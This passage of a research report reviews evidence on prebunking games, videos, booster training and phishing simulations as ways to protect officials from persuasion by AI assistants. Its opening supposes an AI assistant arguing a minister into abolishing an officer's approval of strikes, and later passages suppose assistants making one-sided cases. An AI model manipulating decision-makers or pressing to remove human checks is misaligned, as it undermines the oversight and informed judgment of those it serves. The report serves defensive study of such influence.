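None of the prepared refutations answers this argument. It is also well chosen, because it uses the minister's main reason for requiring approval as a reason to abolish it. If the staff had supplied only the three refutations, and only that morning, McGuire's results suggest that the minister might be no better protected than someone with no preparation. Written reasons for the commitment should help, and so should a few days to think about them. The 2010 meta-analysis is more encouraging, though it can't show how well people resist an argument aimed at their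 own stated reasons.

When the preparation works, the minister can work out a fourth answer from the written reasons instead of having to remember one. The minister answers that rules signed in advance can't account for anything their authors didn't foresee, such as a hospital that happens to use the targeted server. The assistant replies at once that the rules could exempt hospitals. The minister can then point out that the list of exemptions would have to be complete before the first strike, whereas an officer only has to recognize a problem when it comes up.

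The assistant's point about blame is valid even if it raised the point to get rid of the officer. Training that taught the minister only to hold firm would have hidden this weakness in the current arrangement. The minister could take the point to the ministry's lawyers, outside the chat, and ask them to draft a rule that makes the minister answerable for every strike an officer approves. That would fix the problem and keep the officer's approval in place.

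## Do prebunking games and videos make people better judges or only more suspicious?

Technique-based training doesn't depend on foreseeing which arguments an AI system will make. Preparing someone for specific arguments can take hours and still miss some. Psychologists usually deliver technique-based training through online games or short videos, some of which have reached more than a million people. People who finish the training generally trust misleading headlines less, but researchers disagree about whether they also trust accurate headlines less.

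### Playing the villain

The best-known game, Bad News, is free to play in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain as many followers as possible while staying credible. Meters track both, and the player loses if credibility falls to zero. At each step the player chooses what to post, and the game rewards manipulative choices. The player earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people through fake accounts, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling, which means provoking people to get attention and outrage.

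The posts in the game serve as the weakened dose. Players actively practice producing misleading content rather than answering it. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. In Harmony Square, the player stirs up conflict in a peaceful community during an election campaign.

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed Bad News, ran the first large test in 2019 by adding a voluntary survey to the game. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five headlines before and after playing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that ratings of the three false headlines fell by at least d = 0.30, while ratings of the two true ones hardly changed. In a later experiment with misinformation that had actually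 circulated, described in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the game lowered the perceived reliability of misinformation by d = 0.37 and of real news by d = 0.10. Both results suggest that players learned to tell true news from false, but each is based on only two true headlines.

### Ninety seconds on YouTube, nineteen on Instagram

Videos are easier to distribute than a 15-minute game. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). The videos cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating, and ad hominem attacks, which target the person instead of the argument. Each video warns viewers about a technique, explains what is wrong with it and gives a harmless,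 funny example, in one case from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then judged ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. In the first five experiments, one per video, viewers became better at identifying the technique, with effects ranging from d = 0.28 for scapegoating to d = 0.68 for false dichotomies. The videos improved judgments of which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and decisions about which to share (0.10 to 0.22) by less, so learning to identify a technique evidently doesn't fully carry over to distrusting posts that use it.

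The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, and some of them saw a one-question quiz within a day. One headline claimed that a country must either improve its schools or deal with street crime, and viewers had to pick the technique it used from four answers. Roozenbeek and colleagues collected 22,632 answers from viewers and a comparison group, and found that the videos raised correct answers by about 5 percent on average. The effect size was h = 0.09 (h is a counterpart of d for percentages), just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set before the trial as the smallest effect of interest.

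Every headline in the YouTube quiz contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had only become more suspicious could also have scored better, by choosing "none of these" less often.

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested a new 19-second video that warned viewers about emotional manipulation, using a made-up headline that linked yoga to a terrifying cancer. The video ran as an advertisement in February 2025 and reached 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, a poll showed users a fictitious headline and asked them to label it as either fearmongering or a false dilemma. Among people who had watched the video, 59.6 percent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group. A second poll five months later found a similar gap.

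The Instagram comparison is weaker than the YouTube one, though its gap of 21 percentage points is much larger. Only 806 people answered the first poll. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the control group. Birth month should make little difference, but the researchers polled treated users only if they had watched at least half of the video, which about 12 percent did, whereas the control group included people who would have scrolled past it.

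The control group also did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The labels may have confused many people. If so, the video may have helped partly by showing them what one of the labels meant. The poll had no "not manipulative" option, so it couldn't detect excessive suspicion. Van der Linden and colleagues, whose study Google funded, describe identifying a technique as only a first step toward resisting it.

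### Separating judgment from suspicion

Signal detection theory lets researchers measure discrimination and response bias separately. It assumes that each headline strikes a reader as more or less likely to be true. True headlines seem likelier on average, but some false headlines seem likelier than some true ones. The reader accepts any headline that seems likely enough to pass some cut-off.

Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). Response bias depends on where the reader puts the cut-off, written c. If H is the share of true headlines that the reader accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

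d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. A positive c means that the reader leans toward rejecting headlines. Suppose that a reader's answers change as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False headlines accepted | 40% | 28% |
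| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.1 | 0.52 + 0.58 ≈ 1.1 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | 0.03 |

The reader accepts fewer false headlines, but d′ has stayed near 1.1, so only the cut-off has moved. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false headlines has grown from 40 to 42 points, which would wrongly suggest a slight improvement. Because most news that people see is true, the new cut-off could lead to more mistakes overall. With 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, the reader would make 22 mistakes before the training and about 30 after it.

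Most experiments ask people to rate headlines on a seven-point scale instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can treat each point on the scale as a cut-off, then plot the share of true headlines rated at or above it against the share of false ones. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming that people's impressions follow bell curves. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true headline above every false one. An area of 0.73 means that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one 73 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

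### Evidence that games mainly increase suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to raw data from five earlier papers on Bad News and Go Viral!. They measured response bias on an index from −1 (someone who accepts everything) to 1 (someone who rejects everything). The table shows some of their results from before and after the game.

| Participants | Discrimination (area under the curve) | Response bias |
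|---|---|---|
| 13,564 Bad News players, 2019 survey | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| 96 Bad News players, 2020 experiment | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| 102 people in its control group | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| 54 Bad News players, 2021 experiment | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| 56 people in its control group | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| 151 Go Viral! players, 2021 experiment | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
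| 235 people in its control group | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Suspicion rose significantly in seven of the eight groups of players, but discrimination improved significantly in only three. Two of those three gains are open to doubt. In the Go Viral! experiment, the control group also improved significantly, although it had only played Tetris. The 2019 survey used false headlines that the researchers had invented and true ones that had been widely reported. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game* that players rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale even before the game. Many players probably knew that those stories were true, so a general increase in suspicion would mostly have lowered the ratings of the invented ones.

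*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with new data from Canada. Four teams of psychology students each repeated an earlier experiment, with 353 participants altogether. Participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing Bad News or Tetris. Bad News lowered belief in the false tweets by d = 0.58 and in the true ones by d = 0.51, and it didn't improve participants' ability to tell them apart.

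A 2023 experiment in India by Iyengar and colleagues had been the main exception. Its 1,002 participants discriminated considerably better after playing Bad News (d = 0.45). But they had all seen one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues tested the same headlines on 150 Indian participants, but showed half of the participants the two sets in reverse order. Discrimination didn't improve (the area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it), and suspicion didn't rise significantly either.

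Counterbalancing alone doesn't explain the different results, because participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either. The headlines were older by then, and each test still included only two true ones. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect an effect of d = 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Evidence that judgment improves

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

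*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested the game Bad Vaxx in three randomized trials with 2,326 people. Players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. Playing a character who fights misinformation worked better than playing one who spreads it, as players do in Bad News. But a 2026 trial, *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, found no clinically significant difference between another vaccine game, Cranky Uncle, and a control video about climate change.

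A second large analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines 30 experiments with 30,530 people in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, partly through the control groups they share. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but did not improve their discrimination. Financial incentives did improve it, with no increase in strictness. This suggests people may be able to judge headlines better than they usually bother to.

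### Why the analyses disagree

The network meta-analysis's result for inoculation is much less certain than its total sample size suggests. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation alone, as did 2,711 of the 30,530 in an extended analysis. When a scale had an odd number of points, the researchers also treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded the participants who gave them. Bad News experiments normally use a seven-point scale, so this rule may have removed many of their participants.

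Differences in statistical method could explain part of the dispute about discrimination. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's results, the area under the curve rose in seven of the eight groups of players, but never by more than 0.03. An experiment with 50 or 100 players can't reliably detect such a small gain. Simchon and colleagues had a much better chance of finding it because they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an average effect across all the experiments while allowing the effect to vary between them. Both teams could be right if the gain is real but small.

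The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, because suspicion rose in nearly all the groups that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined. They studied only games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. That difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because Simchon and colleagues found no added suspicion for games either.

The choice of headlines and posts probably matters a good deal. When a test has only two or three true headlines, the result can change if participants recognize one of them. The tests also differ in what counts as a correct answer. In the video experiments, participants compared posts that used a manipulation technique with neutral versions, and the manipulative posts were not always false. Anyone who has just learned the technique should do better on such a test. Real news is harder to sort this way, because an accurate report can be emotional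 and a false one calm. Seabrooke and colleagues cite evidence that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarized way, and Bad News teaches players to distrust polarization.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the extended research group that developed modern inoculation. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious misinformation, combining them would produce a more precise estimate with the same flaw. Stafford also mentions an independent study that found more suspicion without better discrimination, but the new analysis still made Stafford more inclined to think that inoculation works. The critics Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also have a stake in the matter, because they have been developing an alternative called inductive learning, in which people learn from many examples instead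 of explicit rules.

Inoculation probably makes people slightly better at telling misleading content from reliable content when the test resembles the training. The original version of Bad News probably also makes many players more suspicious of everything. An official who played it once might catch a few more crude manipulations but would have little reason to feel much better protected.

### Practice with accurate content

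Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News fails to improve discrimination partly because it gives players little practice at recognizing true news. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team included the game's developers, tried to correct this in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In their first experiment, 191 people played Bad News and then rated twelve new headlines, three of which were real news. Half of the participants also tried to identify the technique in each headline and then learned whether the headline was misinformation, what technique it used and whether their rating was right.

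All participants rated another set of headlines before the game and again a week after playing. Among people who had only played the game, ratings of misinformation fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and ratings of real news stayed about the same. People who had also received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more than the game-only group did, and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 standard deviations relative to that group.

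These effects are large, but the feedback may have inflated them. Participants received positive feedback only for ratings near the correct end of the scale, so they may have learned to give more extreme answers. A second experiment included simpler feedback that told people only whether they were right, and Leder and colleagues again found better accuracy a week later.

Adding feedback to the public version of the game had much smaller effects. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in one test with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by d = 0.06 among those who received feedback and did not change significantly among those who only played. Suspicion rose in both groups, by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. Of two other tests, one with 419 players found no significant change, and one with 882 players found that discrimination improved by d = 0.19 and players became slightly less suspicious.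 The researchers did not assign feedback at random in these tests, but collected data with and without it at different times.

Feedback still seems worth including in any training for officials, because it is easy to add and may limit the growth of suspicion. A trainer could mix sound briefings with slanted ones and tell officials whenever they reject a sound one. Without that feedback, an official could finish the exercise thinking every rejection was correct.

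### From labeling a headline to resisting an argument

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants to judge what they saw. A minister discussing a tariff with an AI assistant gets no such instruction, and has to notice a false dilemma while thinking about the tariff itself.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use the training without a prompt. In four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed and could like or share posts as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial or an unrelated one. The inoculation video had no consistent effect on how people responded to real emotional tweets. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed mixed invented posts that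 used several techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts (d = 0.16) only when the whole feed consisted of invented posts designed to test emotional manipulation.

The results with real tweets are not a clear failure, since an emotional tweet isn't always manipulative and people may have had good reasons to share it. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) also got a better result in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, which tested 2,430 people in the United Kingdom on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts and worked better than tagging posts as false.

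Even in a realistic feed, a post is much easier to resist than a conversation, because the reader can scroll past a post and it can't respond to objections. An AI assistant that persuades mainly with facts and evidence may use none of the six Bad News techniques, so someone trained to spot them might wrongly conclude that its argument is sound.

Recognizing a technique does help when the persuader uses it. Suppose the assistant says that the government must either match a neighbor's tariff or lose its steel industry. A minister who has learned about false dilemmas can ask about other options, such as a temporary subsidy or a negotiated quota. But both alternatives may be unworkable, and the training doesn't give the minister the knowledge of steel needed to judge the answer.

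A direct test would have people argue with an AI after the training. The AI would make a sound case to some participants and an unsound one to others. Researchers could then calculate discrimination (d′) as they do for headlines, with H as the share of people persuaded by the sound case and F as the share persuaded by the unsound one. If the training reduced F but left H about the same, people would have become better judges of arguments. If both shares fell and d′ stayed the same, they would only have become harder to persuade.

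## How long does protection last, and can it be renewed?

Most prebunking experiments test people within minutes of the treatment, but a minister may need the protection months later. The few studies with follow-ups suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek et al., 2025) tracked this decline in five experiments with 11,759 Americans and tested whether boosters could reverse it.

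### How quickly the effects fade

The treatment in the first experiment was a text that warned participants about a misleading petition and rebutted it. The petition suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Participants read the petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing the warming (the correct answer is 97). Among people who read the petition immediately, the average estimate fell from 84 to 80 percent without the treatment and rose from 85 to 92 percent with it. The treatment included a message about how far scientists agree, so people could do well partly by remembering that message.

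In the second experiment, participants played the game Bad News and rated how reliable misleading posts were. In the other three, they watched the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial and judged how manipulative posts were. Most saw a 30-second version, which worked as well as the full 108 seconds. The table gives effect sizes relative to untreated people, and its video results come from the last experiment.

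| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster on day 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in 8 days and about a quarter of the rest over the next three weeks. This resembles the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885, in which people forget fastest soon after learning. The decline came much earlier than Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis had suggested, which was after about two weeks. Some researchers had expected protection to grow at first. Because the text rebutted the same petition that people later read, the results don't show whether protection against new arguments needs time to develop, as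 McGuire thought.

The game may still have had some effect after 9 days, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.50) included zero, and the experiment ended up with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. A report by JITSUVAX, a project on vaccine misinformation, found that the effects of the game Bad Vaxx lasted up to 10 days without a booster.

By the 29-day test, 48 percent of participants had dropped out of the text experiment, 47 percent out of the game experiment and 60 percent out of the last video experiment. Dropout was similar across the groups within each experiment, so comparing the groups is still reasonable. But people who return for every survey are probably more conscientious, and they may forget less.

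### Tests that prolong the effect

The video did better in the last of the three experiments than in the first, where its effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks. One difference is that people in the first experiment took the test only once, while everyone in the last one also took it right after watching, which gave them a chance to practice what they had just learned.

The same team had noticed this effect of testing in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021). In one experiment, people played Bad News or Tetris, then rated headlines right afterwards and three more times over three months. In another, people rated headlines right after the game and only once more, two months later. With regular testing, Bad News lowered ratings of misinformation by 0.53 points more than Tetris did, both immediately and after three months. Without regular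 testing, the difference shrank from 0.42 points to 0.15 after two months. These averages appear in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020).

Suspicion of accurate news also faded. In the experiment without regular testing, Bad News players' average rating of real headlines fell from 4.62 to 4.23 after the game but returned to 4.60 two months later. That result is based on three headlines, and the researchers consider the measure unreliable. The experiments were also small: 118 people completed the first and 110 the second. In the second, people with a strong interest in politics made up 44 percent of those who started and 51 percent of those who finished.

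Later experiments compared people who took a test right after watching a video with people who only watched it. Forty-eight hours later, those who had taken the test still judged posts better than a control group (d = 0.42), while those who had only watched the video did no better than the control group (d = 0.01). This is a good reason to end training sessions for officials with a test, which takes a few minutes and may do more for lasting protection than a longer video.

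Testing also makes a more optimistic result from 2026 harder to interpret. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, by the American extremism research lab PERIL, describes a study that followed 2,394 adults. Some of them watched a short video that used Holocaust distortion to illustrate manufactured doubt, the tactic of raising misleading questions to undermine settled facts. All of them then tried to recognize the tactic in a post on an unrelated subject.

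| Time of test | Watched a video | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% | 43% |
| About 2 weeks later | 72% | 58% |
| About 4½ weeks later | 75% | 63% |

The gap between people who had watched a video and people who hadn't shrank from 29 points to 12. The viewers' scores held steady while the others improved, perhaps because the first test had introduced them to the tactic. The viewers had taken the same tests, so we can't tell from their scores how long a video works by itself.

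### What boosters add

In the text experiment, the booster was a second reading of the original message. After 29 days, the effect was d = 0.48 in the boosted group and d = 0.28 in the unboosted group. When Maertens and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the difference was d = 0.19 and not statistically significant, so the second reading may have helped a little or not at all.

For the game, the researchers built a five-minute booster in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. Players who received it remembered more of the original game three weeks later, but their ratings of misinformation did not differ significantly from those of people who had never played.

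The last video experiment compared three boosters. The first repeated the original video. The second kept the alarming part, with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content, but didn't explain any techniques. The third explained the techniques again without the music or the warning. After 29 days, the effect with the explanation booster was d = 0.44, larger than the original video's immediate effect. The effects with the repeated video (0.25) and the warning (0.26) were barely larger than with no booster (0.23).

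Surprisingly, the explanation alone worked much better than the full video, which contained a similar explanation. People may have paid less attention to a video they had already seen, or chance may partly explain the result. Until someone repeats the experiment, the best guess is that a booster should go over the lesson in a new form and leave out the alarm.

New material needs testing, however. Another PERIL video explained collective blame, the tactic of holding a whole group responsible for what some members do. Viewers found the antisemitic claim it used as an example slightly more credible after watching, and a small script change didn't fix the problem. A 20-second video with an AI-generated presenter taught recognition well at first, but its effect faded more than that of the longer videos.

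### Does protection fade because people forget?

Maertens and colleagues compare three explanations for the decline. In the motivation model, the treatment makes people want to defend themselves against misinformation, and protection fades as that motivation weakens. In the memory model, people can resist as long as they remember what they learned. In the combined model, motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, but how long protection lasts depends mainly on how much they remember.

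To compare the models, the researchers gave participants a 12-point quiz about the treatment and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory predicted protection better than motivation did for the text, the game and the video. In the game experiment, motivation predicted protection only through its link with memory. These results fit the combined model, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Attentive people may remember a video better and also judge posts more carefully, even if remembering the video doesn't improve their judgment.

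The boosters offer a stronger test of whether memory matters because the researchers assigned them at random. Reading the text twice improved quiz scores by d = 0.74 compared with reading it once, but it improved protection by only 0.19, and that estimate is uncertain. Repeating the video improved memory slightly more than the explanation-only booster did (0.33 compared with 0.27), but it improved people's judgment much less. Remembering the lesson seems to help, but improving people's memory of it doesn't guarantee better protection.

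The warning-only booster didn't raise motivation, so its failure can't show what greater motivation would do and doesn't count against the motivation model. John Banas, who reviewed the paper, wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that he wasn't sure such a booster was ever going to work, because motivated people still need some content to think about.

PERIL's follow-up also seems to conflict with the memory model. After four and a half weeks, 57 percent of viewers couldn't recall the video, but they still recognized the tactic more often than people who had never seen one. Both findings can hold if people keep a skill after forgetting where they learned it, as most adults do with reading. The quiz in the video experiments partly tested what the video had taught, which is closer to the skill than remembering the video is.

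### A booster schedule for four years in office

Nobody has followed inoculated people through anything close to a four-year term. Even the Instagram trial's second poll came only five months after the video. When a reviewer of the 2025 paper objected to its use of "long-term" for effects measured over 30 days, the researchers replied that memory research uses the term for anything beyond a few seconds.

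The curves still allow a rough calculation. Suppose a trainer repeats a treatment whenever its effect has fallen to a chosen share of the original. The text fell to about half after 8 days and to 38 percent after 29. The video kept 78 percent of its effect after 29 days, so if it continues to fade at a constant rate, it will reach half after

29 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.78) ≈ 81 days.

Four years have 1,461 days, which gives these schedules:

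| Treatment | Share of the effect left when the trainer repeats it | Interval | Boosters in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 50% | 8 days | About 180 |
| Text | 38% | 29 days | About 50 |
| Video, with an immediate test | 50% | 81 days | About 18 |

The video's schedule looks easier partly because the video's initial effect was smaller. Half of that effect is d = 0.15, while the text's effect was still d = 0.28 after 29 days, although the two experiments measured different things.

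All three schedules assume that each booster restores the full effect, which then fades as it did the first time. The text experiment suggests that it may fade more slowly after a booster. Three weeks after the second reading, the effect was 0.48. It would have been about 0.3 if it had recovered fully and then declined as before. But the confidence interval, from 0.29 to 0.66, includes 0.3, so the effect may have faded at the original rate. If every booster doubled the time until the next one was due, a trainer who started with an 8-day interval would need only seven boosters in four years. The researchers told the reviewer that effects would very likely last many months after more than five boosters, but they had tested only one. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, concluded instead that people may need repeated training and testing indefinitely.

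The calculation also assumes that officials forget at the same rate as the people who completed these surveys. A busy minister might forget faster, or might remember better because the work provides regular practice. And the curves show only the effect of time, without repeated attempts at persuasion in between.

The number of subjects is a bigger practical problem. A text treatment covers one claim, so even on the 29-day schedule, a minister with 20 contested issues would need about 1,000 boosters over four years, or nearly one every weekday. Training in techniques covers more subjects, but the video's effect starts out smaller and the game's fades quickly.

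When the date of a decision is known, a trainer can avoid most of this decay by scheduling the booster shortly beforehand. A minister who will decide on a tariff on Thursday could reread the objections and answers that morning, when the text experiment suggests protection is strongest, and keep them at hand during the discussion. This doesn't work when the minister consults an AI assistant every day, because nobody knows beforehand which conversation will matter.

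## Does showing people that they can be fooled make them harder to fool?

Between boosters, protection depends partly on a leader staying alert. Someone who thinks manipulation works only on other people has little reason to stay alert or take training seriously. Some psychologists have therefore tried to weaken this belief, called the illusion of invulnerability, by showing people that they have just been fooled.

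### The belief that it only works on others

In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described one form of the belief, which he called the third-person effect: people expect a media message to influence others more than themselves. Sun, Pan and Shen pooled the research in 2008 and found an average gap of about d = 0.65 between the two expectations.

People have a similar belief about their judgment in general, called the bias blind spot: they notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. When Scopelliti and colleagues surveyed more than 600 Americans for a 2015 paper, over 85 percent rated themselves as less biased than the average American, and only one person said they were more biased.

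Many of those people must be wrong, but the survey doesn't show which ones. A minister could accept every number in it and still feel exempt. In a 2002 study by Pronin, Lin and Ross, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how bias could have affected their ratings and still insisted that the ratings were accurate.

### Three studies with advertisements

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught people to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate appeals to authority in advertisements. An appeal is legitimate if the person in the advertisement is an expert speaking about their own field. A cardiologist recommending a heart drug would pass, but an actor dressed as a cardiologist would not.

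In the first study, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and advertisements with legitimate ones more persuasive, so it did more than raise suspicion. In the second study, people still resisted the illegitimate appeals when they were tested later, outside the laboratory, with advertisements that had not appeared in the training.

The third study compared two ways of convincing people that they were vulnerable to such advertisements. Some participants simply read that they were. Others first looked at an advertisement featuring a fake stockbroker and answered questions about how convincing it was and what they had noticed. They then read that the advertisement had fooled them if they had found it even somewhat convincing and had missed that the stockbroker was a fake. This demonstration produced the most resistance, probably because participants' own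 answers made it harder for them to believe they were exempt.

Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people resist best when they see both that a source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that they are personally vulnerable to it. The evidence that demonstrating vulnerability works better than asserting it is limited, because only one of the three studies compared the two and Sagarin also coauthored the follow-up (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007). The task was also fairly easy, since a person can learn to ask whether a stockbroker is real. That question doesn't help with a one-sided briefing, which has no fake expert to spot.

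### Simulated phishing

Employers use a similar method on a much larger scale. They send staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to get people to click a link or enter a password. Anyone who falls for one sees a web page that explains the mistake and gives advice. Security specialists call this embedded training.

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group. When people in the control group clicked a link, they saw only an error message, so they didn't learn that they had failed a test.

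On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. The email's content mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Training hardly helped with the vacation email, which drew clicks from 31.0 percent of the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent of each training group.

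The average probably understates how much the lesson helped the people who saw it, because the training groups also included employees who had not yet clicked on anything. But teaching only those who click is also a weakness of the method. About a tenth of recipients clicked on a typical email, so the rest received no lesson that month, although 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. The hospital also required a yearly course on computer security, but employees who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier.

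In an earlier trial, the group assigned training did worse than the group without it. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email, and the other half did not. The half assigned training entered a password or took some other dangerous action 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half. A short warning at the top of a suspicious email worked much better. Employees took 998 dangerous actions with the warning and 2,994 without it.

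### The reminder and the lesson

Embedded training combines a demonstration ("you fell for this") with a lesson about how to do better. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, an experiment in which 4,554 employees of a Swiss company each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. One group saw the usual training page after a failure. Another saw no page but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed and would have to complete training if they failed again. The control group received no feedback.

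The table covers employees who entered login details on at least one of the fake websites.

| Response to a failure | Employees who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email to employee and manager | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The email worked about as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues infer that embedded training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that the advice on the page adds little. This fits the idea that people need to learn they are vulnerable more than they need to learn about phishing. But the email also told the employee's manager, so fear of embarrassment or extra work may explain part of its effect. The groups are also small, and the 7.9 percent who failed all three tests in the control group were ten people.

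In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng (2026) gave staff at a Norwegian hospital a survey containing a text intended to make them notice the conflict between knowing about phishing and behaving carelessly, and 38 of 40 agreed with the text. Afterwards, 14 of 32 clicked on a simulated phishing link, compared with 22 of 34 who had answered the same survey without the text. With so few people, the 21-point gap could easily be due to chance. The control group may also have been unusually careless, since only 53 percent of the 753 colleagues who hadn't answered the survey clicked.

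All these trials measured how people handled fake emails, and the results above don't show whether the training also made people ignore genuine ones. Clicks could therefore have dropped because people became more suspicious of all emails, without getting better at spotting fakes. Sagarin and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing legitimate advertisements.

### Lures written by AI

The emails in these trials came from human writers or a security company's library of templates, and the trials in San Diego and Switzerland ended before 2024. AI can now tailor a message to each recipient at little cost. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media posts to generate such emails. Participants rated them more realistic than real phishing emails and generally less suspicious. The more personalized an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (a correlation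 of −0.49).

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines how the amount of workplace detail in an AI-written email affects how convincing people find it. Its participants knew the messages were simulated, so their answers can't show how many would have clicked at work. Neither study tested training, but they suggest that a trainer could now build a demonstration around one person's job and contacts, and that an attacker could do the same. A lesson on spotting clumsy or generic messages would be of little use against such tailored messages.

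### Why a demonstration may fail

Many people never look at the lesson. In the San Diego trial, more than half of all visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. The completion rate was about the same on the first visit as on later ones, so they didn't seem to be tired of the training. They had probably opened their email to do something else.

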